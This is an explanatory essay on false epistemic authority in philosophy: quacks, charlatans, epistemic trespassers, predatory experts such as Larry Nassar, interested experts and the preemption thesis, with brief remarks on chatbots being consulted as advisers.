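# Quacks, charlatans and predatory experts: false epistemic authority in people and in AI advisers

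## What is an epistemic authority, and why do people defer to one?

An epistemic authority is a source that is much more knowledgeable about a subject than a given person and can help that person reach the truth about it. ("Epistemic" means related to knowledge.) Doctors are epistemic authorities for most of their patients, and teachers are for most of their pupils. A false authority does not meet these conditions, but its clients (the people who consult or rely on it) believe that it does. Both are topics in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with how people get knowledge from one another.

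Christoph Jäger's *False Authorities* (2024) introduces the problem with a case from Austria. In 2021 Herbert Kickl, the leader of the right-wing populist Freedom Party (FPÖ), recommended ivermectin to opponents of vaccination as a remedy for Covid-19. Ivermectin is an antiparasitic drug used mainly to deworm livestock. People rushed to pharmacies to buy it, and the media reported serious poisonings. The drug sold out, and for several weeks horse owners could not use it to deworm their animals.

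Kickl had no medical expertise, and Austria's medicines regulator, BASG, had advised against the drug that March. In *Warning against the use of ivermectin for the treatment of COVID-19* (2021), the agency said that ivermectin blocks the virus in the laboratory only at concentrations far above those that approved doses allow, and that it could not rule out toxicity at higher doses. According to Dulle and Seifert's *Ivermectin repurposing for COVID-19* (2025), right-wing parties relied particularly on one laboratory experiment, in which the drug cut the amount of virus in infected cells 5,000-fold within 48 hours. Other researchers later calculated that the concentration used was 35 times the highest level that the approved product produces in the blood.

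On 16 November 2021, the FPÖ member Dagmar Belakowitsch objected in the Nationalrat, the lower house of Austria's parliament, that Kickl had never recommended a horse dewormer (Nationalrat, 2021). She said that ivermectin has uses in human medicine, and that a senior hospital doctor in Munich was treating Covid-19 patients with it successfully. The first claim is true, since doctors prescribe ivermectin for scabies and some worm infections. About two hours later Werner Saxinger, a dermatologist sitting for a rival party, told the Nationalrat that he often prescribed it for scabies, and that a dose high enough to help against Covid-19 would damage the liver and kidneys. An Austrian without medical training who followed the debate therefore had one doctor on each side and could not work out from the pharmacology which was right.

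The story makes Kickl's part in the run on ivermectin sound clearer than it is. *Playing Russian Roulette With COVID-19 “Cures”*, an opinion piece (Betz, 2021), describes FPÖ supporters hoarding the drug and pharmacies in parts of the country running out. But DocCheck reported that Austrian pharmacies had already had a shortage earlier that year, after neighbouring Slovakia recommended ivermectin. Some of the poisoning stories may also be unreliable. In the Bundesrat (2021), the upper house, an FPÖ member read out a newspaper report in which hospitals denied a rumour that an overdose had killed a father and put the rest of the family in intensive care.

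### Why people cannot check everything for themselves

John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) gives the classic argument that telling people to think for themselves is bad general advice. Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer, that his irregular heartbeat is of a particular kind, and that his car stalls because of the carburettor, but he has no evidence of his own for any of these beliefs. He could imagine gathering it for one belief, but not for all, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

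Hardwig argues that a layperson can rationally believe a claim without having evidence for it, if they have good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe it. Typically, the layperson knows that the expert has carried out the kind of inquiry the claim calls for. The layperson may be unable to repeat that inquiry, judge its quality or even follow the expert's explanation of it. Hardwig, for example, believes that relativity physics is correct, but he struggled unsuccessfully with freshman calculus and doubts that he could ever learn why. If such beliefs were irrational, he argues, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them would hold the evidence for a shrinking share of what they believed. Someone who insisted on judging everything independently would also end up with crude, untested beliefs about nearly everything. Hardwig concludes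 that rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself.

Hardwig's claim that B's reasons are evidence only that A knows the subject, and not evidence for p, is open to dispute. If A is usually right about such things, learning what A believes does seem to make p more likely from B's perspective. Hardwig anticipated this objection and replied that it matters little, provided that B's reasons depend on A's.

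That proviso matters in the Austrian case. Hardwig points out that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. Kickl's supporters appealed to Kickl, and Kickl appealed to a recent study, which, as Betz tells it, turned out to be a fraud. The supporters were deferring to authority as everyone routinely does, but nobody at the end of their chain had the evidence. Hardwig also doesn't think laypeople are well placed to notice this. With the right questions they may catch the more obvious quacks, but to go further they would have to know what doctors know or ask other doctors, which would still leave them dependent on experts.

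When A tells B something, philosophers call it testimony, whether it is a lecture on virology or a remark about the time. Deference is believing something because an authority says so. Philosophers have long disputed whether the authority's word should replace B's own reasons or be weighed alongside them. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022), a survey of the field, describes another disagreement, about what a speaker does in telling somebody something. On one view, B treats A's statement as a piece of evidence, much like a reading on an instrument. On another, a speaker who tells B that p also invites B's trust or gives a kind of guarantee, so B may pass any demand for justification back to the speaker.

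Talk of invitation and guarantee fits people better than instruments, and here philosophers distinguish trust from reliance. To rely on something is to expect with some confidence that it will behave in a certain way. People can rely on other people in the same sense that they rely on thermometers. In Jäger's example, an FBI agent relies on a criminal to lead the way to a crime scene, and will not feel let down if the criminal goes somewhere else. Someone who trusts a person reacts differently when things go wrong. A patient feels betrayed by a doctor who has lied, rather than annoyed as they would be by a faulty thermometer. Trust may not even require reliance. Parents may leave their teenagers the house for a weekend, trusting them not to wreck it, even though they think it quite likely that they will.

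Trust can concern how someone will act or what they know. A patient trusts a doctor to choose a suitable treatment, and also to know which treatments are suitable. Jäger calls trust in someone's knowledge epistemic trust.

### Experts and authorities

Most philosophers in this debate distinguish experts from authorities, although the two words are near synonyms in everyday speech. The reason for the distinction becomes clear when one tries to define an expert.

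The most influential definition is Alvin Goldman's. In its 2018 version, a person is an expert in a field if and only if they have more true beliefs and fewer false beliefs about it than most people do, and the absolute number of their true beliefs is very substantial. This last threshold excludes people who are only a little less ignorant than most.

Michel Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* takes up objections to both parts. Suppose a herbalist suspends judgment on everything to do with conventional medical trials. The herbalist then has no false beliefs about a new cancer treatment, while the oncologists testing it may well have several, since people who investigate a question form more beliefs about it and some will be wrong. Anyone who wanted to know about the treatment would still ask the oncologists, so having fewer false beliefs looks like a poor requirement.

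Croce's character Emma poses a problem for Goldman's threshold. She has grown up in a closed community under a faith healer and has read an introductory medical textbook. She falls far short of the threshold, yet she can correct many of her neighbours' mistakes. If the point of having experts is that they help laypeople, it is hard to say why Emma should not count as one in her community.

Goldman also offered a second definition based on that point, in which an expert is someone who can help others, especially laypeople, solve problems or carry out tasks in a field that they could not manage alone, by passing on knowledge or skill. Croce thinks this picks out the wrong people, and that an expert is someone who can advance the field. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts*, agrees that the helping definition fails, because a brilliant researcher may be hopeless at explaining anything and a good teacher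 may fall well short of being an expert.

An expert knows much more about a field than most people do, whereas whether someone is an authority depends on who is asking. In another example of Croce's, which Jäger borrows, a grandmother can be an authority for her grandson on how fish breathe without being an ichthyologist. Most parents are authorities on elementary algebra for their small children, though they know no more algebra than other adults. Emma, too, can be an authority for her neighbours without being an expert.

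It works in the other direction as well. Dylan Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, describes expertise as a quality a person has and authority as a status one person has in relation to another, a status that gives the other a reason to believe differently. Popowicz is happy to call the newspaper astrologer Mystic Meg an expert in astrology without believing that the planets influence anyone. (On Goldman's truth-counting definition she would qualify only if the field is what astrologers hold, and not what the planets do.)

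### Thinking someone an authority, and being right about it

Some definitions make a source's authority for a client depend on what the client thinks of it. C. S. Lewis wrote that believing something on authority only means believing it because someone you think trustworthy has told you. In a more recent version, Sofia Bokros counts a person as your authority on a claim if you judge that person likely to be more accurate about it than you would be on your own. These definitions explain behaviour well, since people act on the authorities they think they have. They also fit a familiar way of speaking, as in "He was your authority on the matter, all right, but he shouldn't have been."

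These subjective definitions have a problem, because believing that someone knows more than you does not mean that they do. Under these definitions, two equally ignorant people could be each other's authority on the same question. Kickl would also have been a real rather than a false authority on Covid-19 treatment for everyone who believed in him.

By contrast, a purely objective definition makes a source your authority if it actually is well ahead of you on the subject, whether or not you have noticed. Under this definition, we can tell the person who took the dewormer that Kickl is not their authority on medicine, whatever they may think, because he does not know more about it than they do in the relevant way. Two people also can no longer be each other's authority on the same point. But the client's own view no longer matters, so a virologist whom nobody on a street has ever heard of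 would be an authority for everyone who lives there.

Jäger combines the two in what he calls a recognised epistemic authority. His first definition is that a source is an authority for a client when the client correctly believes that the source is significantly ahead. The client's belief meets the subjective requirement, and its correctness meets the objective one. Communication researchers Bartsch, Neuberger and colleagues (2025) similarly hold, in *Epistemic authority in the digital public sphere*, that an authority needs both a perceived and an actual advantage in knowledge.

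The lead must be on a particular subject, which may be as small as a single fact. A friend in Kuala Lumpur is your authority on whether it is raining there. The lead also holds at a particular time. Jäger takes an example from Linda Zagzebski in which a doctor whose advice has always been sound suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day. The patient should then stop treating that doctor as an authority. The lead also concerns a particular kind of intellectual benefit, because one scientist may have more true beliefs about a topic while a colleague understands it more deeply. Finally, the lead must be significant. Someone who is right 90% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 87% of the time, although Jäger allows that a small lead may count when the stakes are high.

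A lead alone does the client no good, however. Specialists lean on background knowledge and technical vocabulary, and one who is too far ahead may be unable to get anything across to a beginner. Jäger's second definition therefore keeps everything in the first and adds what the lead is for: the client correctly believes that the source, because it is significantly ahead, has the capacity to help the client reach his or her own epistemic goals. This is Goldman's helping idea again, moved from experts to authorities, where Croce had already put it. (Jäger goes on to require that the source reliably use this capacity, a condition that deals with competent people who deceive.)

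People consult experts with different goals, and not only to gain true beliefs. Popowicz compares asking Peter Higgs about particle physics with seeing a family doctor. The layperson who asks Higgs wants some true beliefs and has nothing to contribute. A patient wants a basis for decisions, knows things the doctor does not, such as where it hurts, and may care more about quality of life than its length. A source that would serve Higgs's questioner well could serve the patient badly.

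Under either of Jäger's definitions, the client's belief has to be true, not just supported by good reasons. Even a careful person can therefore end up with a false authority. The Austrians who took ivermectin on Kickl's word believed that he could help them find out how to treat Covid-19. He could not, so he was a false authority for them, even if he was sincere.

Jäger uses the word "source" so that the definitions can also cover traditions and AI systems, though he then discusses only people. Bartsch and colleagues list technologies alongside professional experts among the authorities that people consult. A language model is an AI system that developers train on huge quantities of text so that it can produce text, and today's chatbots run on such models. Chatbots immediately give fluent answers to questions about a rash, a lease or a drug dose, so people have come to use them as advisers,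 whether or not they qualify as epistemic authorities.

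## What separates a quack from a charlatan, and does the difference matter?

Calling Kickl a false authority doesn't specify which kind he was. People become false authorities in very different ways, and some never wanted to.

Jäger's example of an unintended false authority is Uma Narayan, an Indian philosopher who taught at a Western university. Students kept asking her about Indian novels in English or goddess worship in South India, although she specialised in neither. They treated her authority as if it extended to these subjects, and she did nothing to encourage them. Emmalon Davis, from whom Jäger takes the case, thinks the students wronged Narayan, partly because their questions used up her time and energy.

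A fake authority, by contrast, wants people to treat him as a real one. Jäger uses "fake" as in "fake gun", which is not a gun, rather than as in "fake news", which is still news. He divides incompetent fake authorities by what they believe about their own competence. A quack wrongly believes he is competent enough to help his clients. A charlatan does not believe this, or even knows he is incompetent. Jäger's quacks include Rasputin, the Siberian healer who won the trust of the last tsar's family, and a present-day German "druid" who says the wizard Merlin raised him. His charlatans are impostors and confidence tricksters such as Cagliostro, the eighteenth-century adventurer who posed as a count and sold magical cures.

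| Type | Wants to be treated as an authority? | View of own competence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended false authority | No | Any | Narayan, on subjects outside her field |
| Quack | Yes | Believes himself competent | Rasputin |
| Charlatan | Yes | Does not believe himself competent, or knows that he is not | Cagliostro |

Jäger admits that these meanings are partly his own invention, since many people use "quack" and "charlatan" interchangeably. The examples also involve some guesswork, because Rasputin, for instance, is a quack only if he believed in his own powers.

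Authority depends on knowing much more than a particular client, so a quack may overrate himself, underrate his clients, or both. Someone who knows exactly how little pharmacology he has studied can still be a quack if he wrongly assumes that his clients have studied even less.

### Someone with no view of his own competence

Jäger defines charlatans in two different ways. In the body of the paper, a charlatan is a fake authority who does not believe himself competent. In the abstract and both tables, a charlatan is a fake authority who believes himself incompetent. Someone with no belief either way about his competence meets only the first definition, just as most people have no belief about whether the number of stars in the galaxy is even or odd.

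Suppose an influencer recommends doses of food supplements, enjoys the status this brings, and has never asked herself whether she knows enough to do it. She is a charlatan, like Cagliostro, under the wording in the body of Jäger's paper, but neither a quack nor a charlatan under the wording in the tables. Jäger has no other category for an incompetent fake authority. The same is true of someone who has thought about whether they know enough and honestly can't decide.

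The broader wording seems better, and not only because it leaves nobody out. Anyone who offers himself as an authority implies to clients that he thinks he can help them. If he lacks that belief, he is misleading them about what he thinks, even if he has never concluded that he can't help. The drawback is that "charlatan" now covers people who never planned to deceive anyone.

Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* describes a speaker who looks a lot like this influencer. A liar has to think he knows the truth, because he wants to lead people away from it. A bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose and hides that he doesn't care whether it is true. Bullshit can therefore be true, just as a counterfeit can be a perfect copy.

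Frankfurt illustrates this with a story about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who had just had her tonsils out, told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over.

Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she had no idea how such a dog feels. Frankfurt reads this as an objection that she was not even trying to get it right, rather than an accusation that she was lying or mistaken.

A person can have no view of his own competence without being a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt is concerned with a speaker's attitude to the truth of what he says, while Jäger is concerned with what a speaker believes about his own abilities. A healer could think hard about each patient, and care very much about being right, without ever having wondered whether someone with no training could be right. A bullshitter may know that he is ignorant, which makes him a charlatan by either wording, or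 he may even be an expert who has stopped caring whether what he says is true.

Still, the two conditions probably often go together, since someone who doesn't care whether his answers are right has little reason to ask whether he is able to get them right. Frankfurt thinks that people cannot avoid bullshit when they have to talk about things they know nothing about, and that the habit gradually weakens their normal attention to how things are. A charlatan who knows at first that he is a fraud might, after enough years of this, stop considering whether he is one. Philosophers have more recently applied Frankfurt's term to chatbots.

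People who deceive themselves are harder to classify. Suppose a healer's patients keep getting worse, and he explains each case away because he would hate to discover that he has no gift. If he comes to believe sincerely in his gift, he is a quack, though a less innocent one than a healer who never had evidence against himself. But some philosophers think that self-deceivers still know the truth at some level while believing the opposite. On that view the healer is both a quack, because he believes he is competent, and a charlatan, because he knows he is not. Jäger discusses self-deception only in competent experts who prey on their clients, so he doesn't say how he would classify this healer. His distinction is clear only for people who have one settled belief about their own competence, which many people lack.

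### Trespassers, pseudoexperts and phoney experts

Other philosophers have sorted much the same people by different criteria. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2018) introduces the term "epistemic trespasser" for someone with expertise in one field who passes judgment in another where he lacks it. One of Ballantyne's examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer and the common cold. When researchers found no such benefits in their studies, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. Manufacturers of vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign. Pauling went outside his field on his own initiative, unlike Narayan, whose students led her outside hers.

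A trespasser who wants people to treat him as an authority could be either a quack or a charlatan. Ballantyne expects most trespassers not to realise they are trespassing. He relies on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who are ignorant of a subject tend not to notice their ignorance. The usual explanation is that recognising a correct answer takes the same knowledge as producing one.

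Ballantyne also draws on research showing that skills often do not carry over from one setting to another, and that people may apply them anyway without noticing that anything is wrong. In one study, researchers included a strange question among ordinary mathematics problems for schoolchildren: a ship is carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, so how old is the captain? About three quarters of the children gave a number. One who had answered 36 explained that it was easy because he only had to add. Pauling may have felt much the same about vitamin C. But Ballantyne infers what trespassers believe from general psychology, and he has no survey of trespassers to show how many are sincere.

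Not every trespasser is a false authority, either. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that a justified trespasser must also have a good sense of when to defer, and to whom.

*Pseudoexpertise* (Fuhrer, Cova and colleagues, 2021) defines a pseudoexpert as someone who seeks the public standing that laypeople give to experts and acts like one, but cannot or will not do an expert's job for them, in a field where real experts would do it better. This definition leaves out several people whom Jäger would include. A con artist who needs to fool only one victim may have no interest in public standing. A crystal healer cannot be a pseudoexpert in crystal healing, because the field has no real experts, though he may well be a pseudoexpert in medicine.

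Fuhrer and colleagues divide pseudoexperts into the incompetent and the malevolent, so quacks and charlatans mostly fall into the same group, the incompetent. Their main example is Stéphane Bourgoin, whom the French media treated for some 30 years as a leading expert on serial killers. Bourgoin said that he had trained with the FBI and interviewed 77 serial killers, and that a murderer had killed his wife in California in 1976. An investigation found that he had not been married in 1976 and had never trained with the FBI, and he eventually confessed to his lies.

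Bourgoin's lies about his credentials don't prove that he was a charlatan, though he looks like one. He knew the credentials were false, but he may still have thought himself competent, since someone who has spent decades writing books about serial killers could easily come to believe that he understands them. Jäger's definition would make him a quack if he sincerely believed he was an expert, even though he lied about how he became one.

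*The Legitimacy of Pseudo-Expert Discourse in the Public Sphere* (Sorial, 2017) describes "phoney experts" who imitate the way experts talk to make discredited views look legitimate. Fuhrer and colleagues read this imitation as cynical, which would make phoney experts charlatans. But a quack can imitate experts sincerely. If he is convinced that vaccines are dangerous, he has good reason to copy the style of a medical journal, because he thinks his view deserves the same respect.

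### Does it help to believe one's own claims?

Clients have more reason to care about the difference if quacks are more convincing than charlatans, as the biologist Robert Trivers's theory of self-deception suggests. He proposed that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. On his theory, real confidence is hard to fake, and someone who believes what he says has no nervousness to hide.

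In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested this with 288 people in Munich. The participants took a short intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. The experimenters then told half of them that they could later earn €15 by persuading other people, face to face, that they had done well. The other half were not told this. Everyone then privately estimated the probability that they were among the top two in their group, and the chance of winning a prize gave them a reason to answer honestly.

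Since half of the participants must be in the top two, accurate estimates would average about 50%. People who expected nothing further averaged 57.8%, and people who expected to have to persuade someone averaged 62.0%. This difference is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant without one participant who put the chance at 5%. But Schwardmann and van der Weele repeated the experiment with 400 people and found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%.

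They then tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. Each would-be persuader received a hint about their result that was right three times out of four, so luck alone made some people more confident than others who had done equally well. Each persuader then met four "employers" in turn and, in one sentence, stated their percentage chance of being in the top two. The employers could earn money by working out who really was. They rated people who had received a favourable hint 5.7 points higher than people with the same result who had received an unfavourable one. Schwardmann and van der Weele estimate that each extra percentage point of private confidence added about 0.32 points to the employer's rating.

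Part of this came from what people said, since confident people named higher numbers. But private confidence still helped when the researchers held the stated number constant. If two people both said "80 per cent", the one who believed it more tended to be rated higher. This is about as close as an experiment has come to comparing a quack with a charlatan who makes the same claim, and the quack was rated higher. This result is less certain than the main one because people chose what number to say.

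The advantage is also small. Expecting to persuade someone raised private confidence by four to six points, and each point was worth 0.32 points in an employer's rating, so the total gain was only one or two points. The employers also had only a few seconds and a single sentence to judge by, while a practised charlatan may have spent years learning to look sincere.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimated their performance more when they expected to have to persuade others, and that the extra confidence made them more persuasive. One of the researchers, William von Hippel, had developed the theory with Trivers. When participants could gather information about how they had done, they searched in ways likely to bring them good news. This suggests how a person who expects to have to convince others might become a quack without ever deciding to deceive anyone, by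 looking for encouragement and finding it.

These experiments leave out an advantage that charlatans have over quacks. As Fuhrer and colleagues point out, speakers who don't care about accuracy are free to tell an audience whatever it finds surprising, flattering or easy to follow. A quack can only say what he believes. He may be more convincing when he says that vitamin C cures colds, but a charlatan can find out what people want cured and choose his claims to match.

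### Catching, blaming and stopping them

Confidence can backfire once people learn how well an adviser has really done. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney and colleagues (2019) had participants judge possible collaborators and advisers who seemed either overconfident or cautious, then revealed how these people had performed. Participants preferred the overconfident ones at first. After seeing the results, they thought worse of people who had expressed their overconfidence in words than of cautious people, but they still preferred people who had shown it only in their manner to cautious ones. This is probably because a spoken claim is easier to prove wrong than a confident manner.

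Tenney and colleagues compared confident people with cautious ones, not sincere people with frauds. Still, their result suggests that an adviser loses credibility when claims that others can check turn out to be wrong, whether or not he believed them. It also suggests that the quack's particular advantage, the conviction in his manner, is a kind of confidence that people still trust after a mistake.

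Sincere error is harder to detect than fraud if the client is looking for signs of dishonesty. A charlatan has something to hide, and investigators may find it. Those who exposed Bourgoin found that his biography was false, and they didn't have to show that his profiles of murderers were wrong. An honest quack has no such secret. However, in laboratory studies people are only slightly better than chance at spotting lies, so a client who relies on an adviser's manner would miss many charlatans too.

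Testing an adviser's abilities can expose both quacks and charlatans. A quack should be easier to test because he expects to pass, but he may not accept the result if he fails. Pauling did not conclude from the failed studies that he had been wrong about vitamin C. A quack's account of his own record is unreliable even when he is honest, because he may have looked mainly for successes, as the participants in Soldà and colleagues' study did.

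The distinction matters more for blame. A charlatan, unlike a quack, misleads clients about what he thinks he can do for them. But sincerity excuses some quacks more than others. Someone who has never seen evidence against his remedy has a fairly good excuse. Pauling's excuse was weaker once the studies had come out, and a healer who avoids finding out what happened to his patients has hardly any.

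Ballantyne's main argument deals with trespassers who realise they are trespassing. If you know that a question calls for evidence or skills you lack, he argues, you have a reason to be less confident in your answer. This doesn't directly apply to a quack who thinks he lacks nothing. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, therefore insists that a good account must explain what is wrong with trespassing even when the trespasser doesn't acknowledge it. One natural answer is that people who offer expert advice take on a duty to find out whether they are able to give it, so a quack who never checked has failed in that duty even though he has told no lies.

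Quacks and charlatans also call for different remedies, at least in principle. A quack lacks information about himself, so providing it might help. Ballantyne suggests that trespassers either learn the other field, keep their confident opinions to narrower questions, or work with someone who has the missing expertise. None of this would do much to change a charlatan, who already knows what he lacks or doesn't care. He needs a reason to stop, such as a penalty or the loss of his audience. But Ballantyne expects many trespassers to remain unconvinced, and a quack who won't listen may also have to be stopped by others.

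Rules that protect clients can often apply regardless of what the adviser believes, because a quack can mislead people as badly as a charlatan can. Sorial argues that the law should regulate pseudo-expert speech that clearly affects public health or safety, and that speakers have a responsibility not to deceive or mislead audiences who take them for experts.

Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, argues for such a rule in court. In 1988 Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV, spat in a guard's face, and a jury convicted him of attempted murder. Saliva does not transmit HIV, but two of the prosecution's "experts on HIV", a psychologist with no medical training and an orthopaedic surgeon who had researched Aids on her own, testified that a person could catch the virus this way. A specialist who ran an HIV research programme testified for the defence that nobody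 had ever shown this. The appeal court upheld the conviction because the jury had chosen to believe the prosecution's witnesses.

Satta allows that the psychologist and the surgeon may have testified in bad faith, but argues that they were trespassing either way and that this was an essential part of what went wrong. He proposes that expert witnesses should make no claim outside their own field if only a qualified expert may normally make that kind of claim. A judge would apply this rule by comparing the witness's training and experience with the question at issue, without having to decide whether the witness is sincere.

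## Can a competent expert be a false authority?

A rule like Satta's keeps untrained witnesses from posing as experts, but it doesn't stop people with the right training from using that training to deceive. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Jennifer Lackey described one such group, "predatory experts," who use the authority of their expertise as cover for preying on people within their own field.

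Her main example is Larry Nassar, who spent almost two decades as a team doctor for USA Gymnastics. He sexually abused hundreds of girls and young women while pretending to treat them, and in 2018 a court sentenced him to up to 175 years in prison. Jäger recounts that coaches and colleagues who thought highly of Nassar regularly sent him patients. One former patient told the court that he had also deceived her mother, who was present at her appointments.

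### Competence and performance

Nassar fits none of the types in Jäger's first classification, because the people it describes all lack knowledge that their clients think they have. Nassar was a trained doctor and, as far as Jäger can tell, knew which treatments were appropriate.

Patients trust a doctor to choose the least harmful of the methods that work equally well. Suppose an MRI scan would show a broken ankle at least as well as a 40-year-old X-ray machine that exposes the patient to a lot of radiation. The patient trusts the doctor to know this and to use MRI. Nassar probably had this kind of knowledge, but he used inappropriate methods and led his patients to believe that these were appropriate. Some reports suggest that he told outright lies. Jäger points out that he did not always need to, since a doctor who carries out a procedure implies that it is the right one.

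Nassar's patients wanted, among other things, the truth about their treatment, and he systematically kept it from them. Jäger concludes that Nassar was a real expert but a false authority for the patients he deceived. Jäger's second definition doesn't give this result, because it requires only that the source have the capacity to help and that the client correctly believe this, and Nassar had that capacity. Jäger therefore keeps this requirement as a competence condition and adds a performance condition. Under his third definition, a source is a recognised epistemic authority for a client if and only if the client correctly believes that the source has this capacity and reliably uses it in suitable circumstances.

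Nassar's patients correctly believed that he was competent, but they were mistaken about his performance. Jäger considers their trust natural and well justified, given that Nassar was the doctor of a national team. Checking his qualifications would only have confirmed his competence.

Jäger uses the term "non-performers" for competent fake authorities who fail the performance condition. He divides them, as he did quacks and charlatans, by what they believe about themselves. A witting non-performer knows that he does not reliably help his clients, while an unwitting one thinks that he does. Jäger counts Nassar as witting, because the public evidence suggests that Nassar knew he was deceiving people. He finds unwitting non-performers harder to identify, but suggests predatory experts who rationalise what they do as an example.

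Lackey's definition implies that predatory experts have epistemic authority and abuse it. She and Jäger agree about what Nassar knew and did, so their dispute is partly about the word "authority". Jäger's usage keeps the link between being an authority and helping people find out the truth, which is why people consult authorities.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Jäger holds that to perform reliably, an authority must use its ability often enough over a large and varied enough run of cases. What counts as enough depends on the context, and the threshold is higher when a client's life depends on the answer than in everyday matters. He sets no exact threshold, but he thinks the rate should be above 50% and may have to be considerably higher in many situations.

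For yes-or-no questions, requiring an expert to use her ability for her clients just over 50% of the time would be far too lenient. Imagine an expert who works out the right answer 90% of the time but gives clients her real view on only 60% of questions and tells them the opposite on the rest. Her clients hear the correct answer just 58% of the time. A client who could get 60% right without help would do better to ignore her, even though she meets the requirement. A better minimum is that clients who rely on the source do clearly better than they would alone.

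The result also depends on which answers one counts. Nassar may have given plenty of accurate advice about ordinary injuries, so he might pass quite a high threshold if all his medical statements were counted together. Jäger can reply that authority is relative to a subject, and that Nassar was unreliable on whether the treatments he used as cover were appropriate. But if critics can make the subject as narrow as they like, an honest doctor with one mistaken belief becomes a false authority on that point. The requirement of a large and varied run of cases limits this, though Jäger gives no rule for how narrowly to define a subject.

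One person can be a real authority for some clients and a false one for others. Jäger allows that a predatory expert may write papers that correctly inform his colleagues, or help clients he does not prey on. He may even help his victims on other occasions. A good reputation is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A former patient who recommends such a doctor may be telling the truth about her own treatment, but her recommendation may bring him another victim.

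Competent people can also fail their clients through no fault of their own. A referee asked Jäger about someone who tries her best to help while a demon deceives her about the results. Jäger answered that she would not be reliably exercising her ability, because reliability requires success. A more ordinary case is a good doctor whose laboratory keeps mixing up the blood samples without her knowledge. If a faulty laboratory doesn't count as an unsuitable circumstance, she is an unwitting non-performer. In Jäger's scheme that makes her a fake authority, like an abuser who has convinced himself that his treatments work. Calling someone a fake authority in this sense means that her clients are getting bad answers, whether or not she is to blame.

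### Experts with something to gain

Experts who have a stake in what their clients believe are far more common than experts who set out to prey on them. In *The Interested Expert Problem and the Epistemology of Juries*, Guerrero (2021) defines an interested expert as someone who is unusually good at answering certain questions and has values or preferences on the topic that others need not share. His invented examples include a lung specialist who campaigns for stricter cigarette regulation after years of treating cancer patients, and a biochemist who works for a company that develops genetically modified crops and campaigns for rules permitting them.

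Guerrero separates narrow interests, such as one's own wealth and health or those of close friends and family, from broad interests in what is better for other people. The biochemist sincerely believes the crops would reduce hunger, but she also works for a company that makes them, so she may well have both kinds of interest. Guerrero leaves out people with only narrow interests and focuses on the rest, who he thinks cause enough trouble on their own.

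On Jäger's account, a financial stake doesn't by itself make someone a false authority. A surgeon who earns a fee for every knee operation, but recommends one only to patients who need it, meets both conditions. The stake matters if it affects what she tells them. Guerrero worries that interests may influence how experts filter evidence, what they expect to find before they look, and whether they tell the whole truth. A surgeon who regularly concealed her doubts about an operation would be a witting non-performer. If the fees had gradually made her overrate the operation, she would be an unwitting one. Guerrero adds that people can deceive themselves about their motives and mistake an interest in their own income for concern about others.

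The surgeon's fee depends on whether patients agree to an operation, not on how they look after the wound, so she could be a false authority on whether to operate and a real one on how to recover. A second opinion on whether to operate would help if it came from a surgeon on a fixed salary. Guerrero thinks the problem is worst when everyone with the relevant expertise has an interest in the same answer. A similar worry arises about AI advisers that serve someone other than the user.

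### The preemption thesis

Lackey introduced predatory experts mainly to argue against preemption, the view that an authority's word should replace the client's own reasons on a question. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority, and Zagzebski applied it to belief in a 2012 book. Zagzebski's example is a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. A driver who accepts the law's authority may still be aware of being in a hurry or afraid of a fine, but these considerations don't count towards the decision.

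In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey calls the main argument for this view the Track Record Argument. Raz imagines a person who makes up his own mind first and then gives some extra weight to the authority's answer because he knows it is better at such questions. His error rate falls to the authority's where the extra weight is enough to change his mind, but stays at his own higher rate everywhere else. He can therefore match the authority only by letting its judgment replace his own every time.

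An example with numbers makes it easier to see what this proves. Take yes-or-no questions on which either answer is equally likely at the outset. An authority gets 90% of them right and a client working alone gets 60%. Assume also that they are independent, meaning that the client has the same 60% chance of being right whether or not the authority is right. Over 100 questions, the results would on average look like this:

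| | Authority right | Authority wrong | Chance that the authority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client agrees | 54 | 4 | 93% |
| Client disagrees | 36 | 6 | 86% |

A client who always follows the authority gets 90 answers right. If she instead trusts herself in a random half of the 42 cases where they disagree, she gets 75 right. Raz is correct that she should adopt the authority's answer every time, because when they disagree the authority is six times as likely to be right as she is.

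But she can still use her own view to judge whether the authority's answer is 93% or 86% likely to be correct, which could matter to a patient deciding whether to have a risky operation at once or see another doctor first. If she discards her own view, she must treat every answer as 90% likely to be correct. The track-record argument therefore supports following the authority's verdict, but it does not show that the client's reasons are worthless. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, also argue formally that preemption is false, given reasonable assumptions about reliability.

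Lackey makes a related point about an experiment that Zagzebski cites in support of preemption. A green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75% of the trials and are right only 62.5% of the time. Zagzebski infers that people should follow an expert's advice all the time. Lackey replies that they could do this without discarding their other reasons, if they treated the expert's word as strong enough to outweigh them. The client in the table does this if she weighs correctly, since odds of 9 to 1 for the authority's answer always outweigh odds of 3 to 2 for her own.

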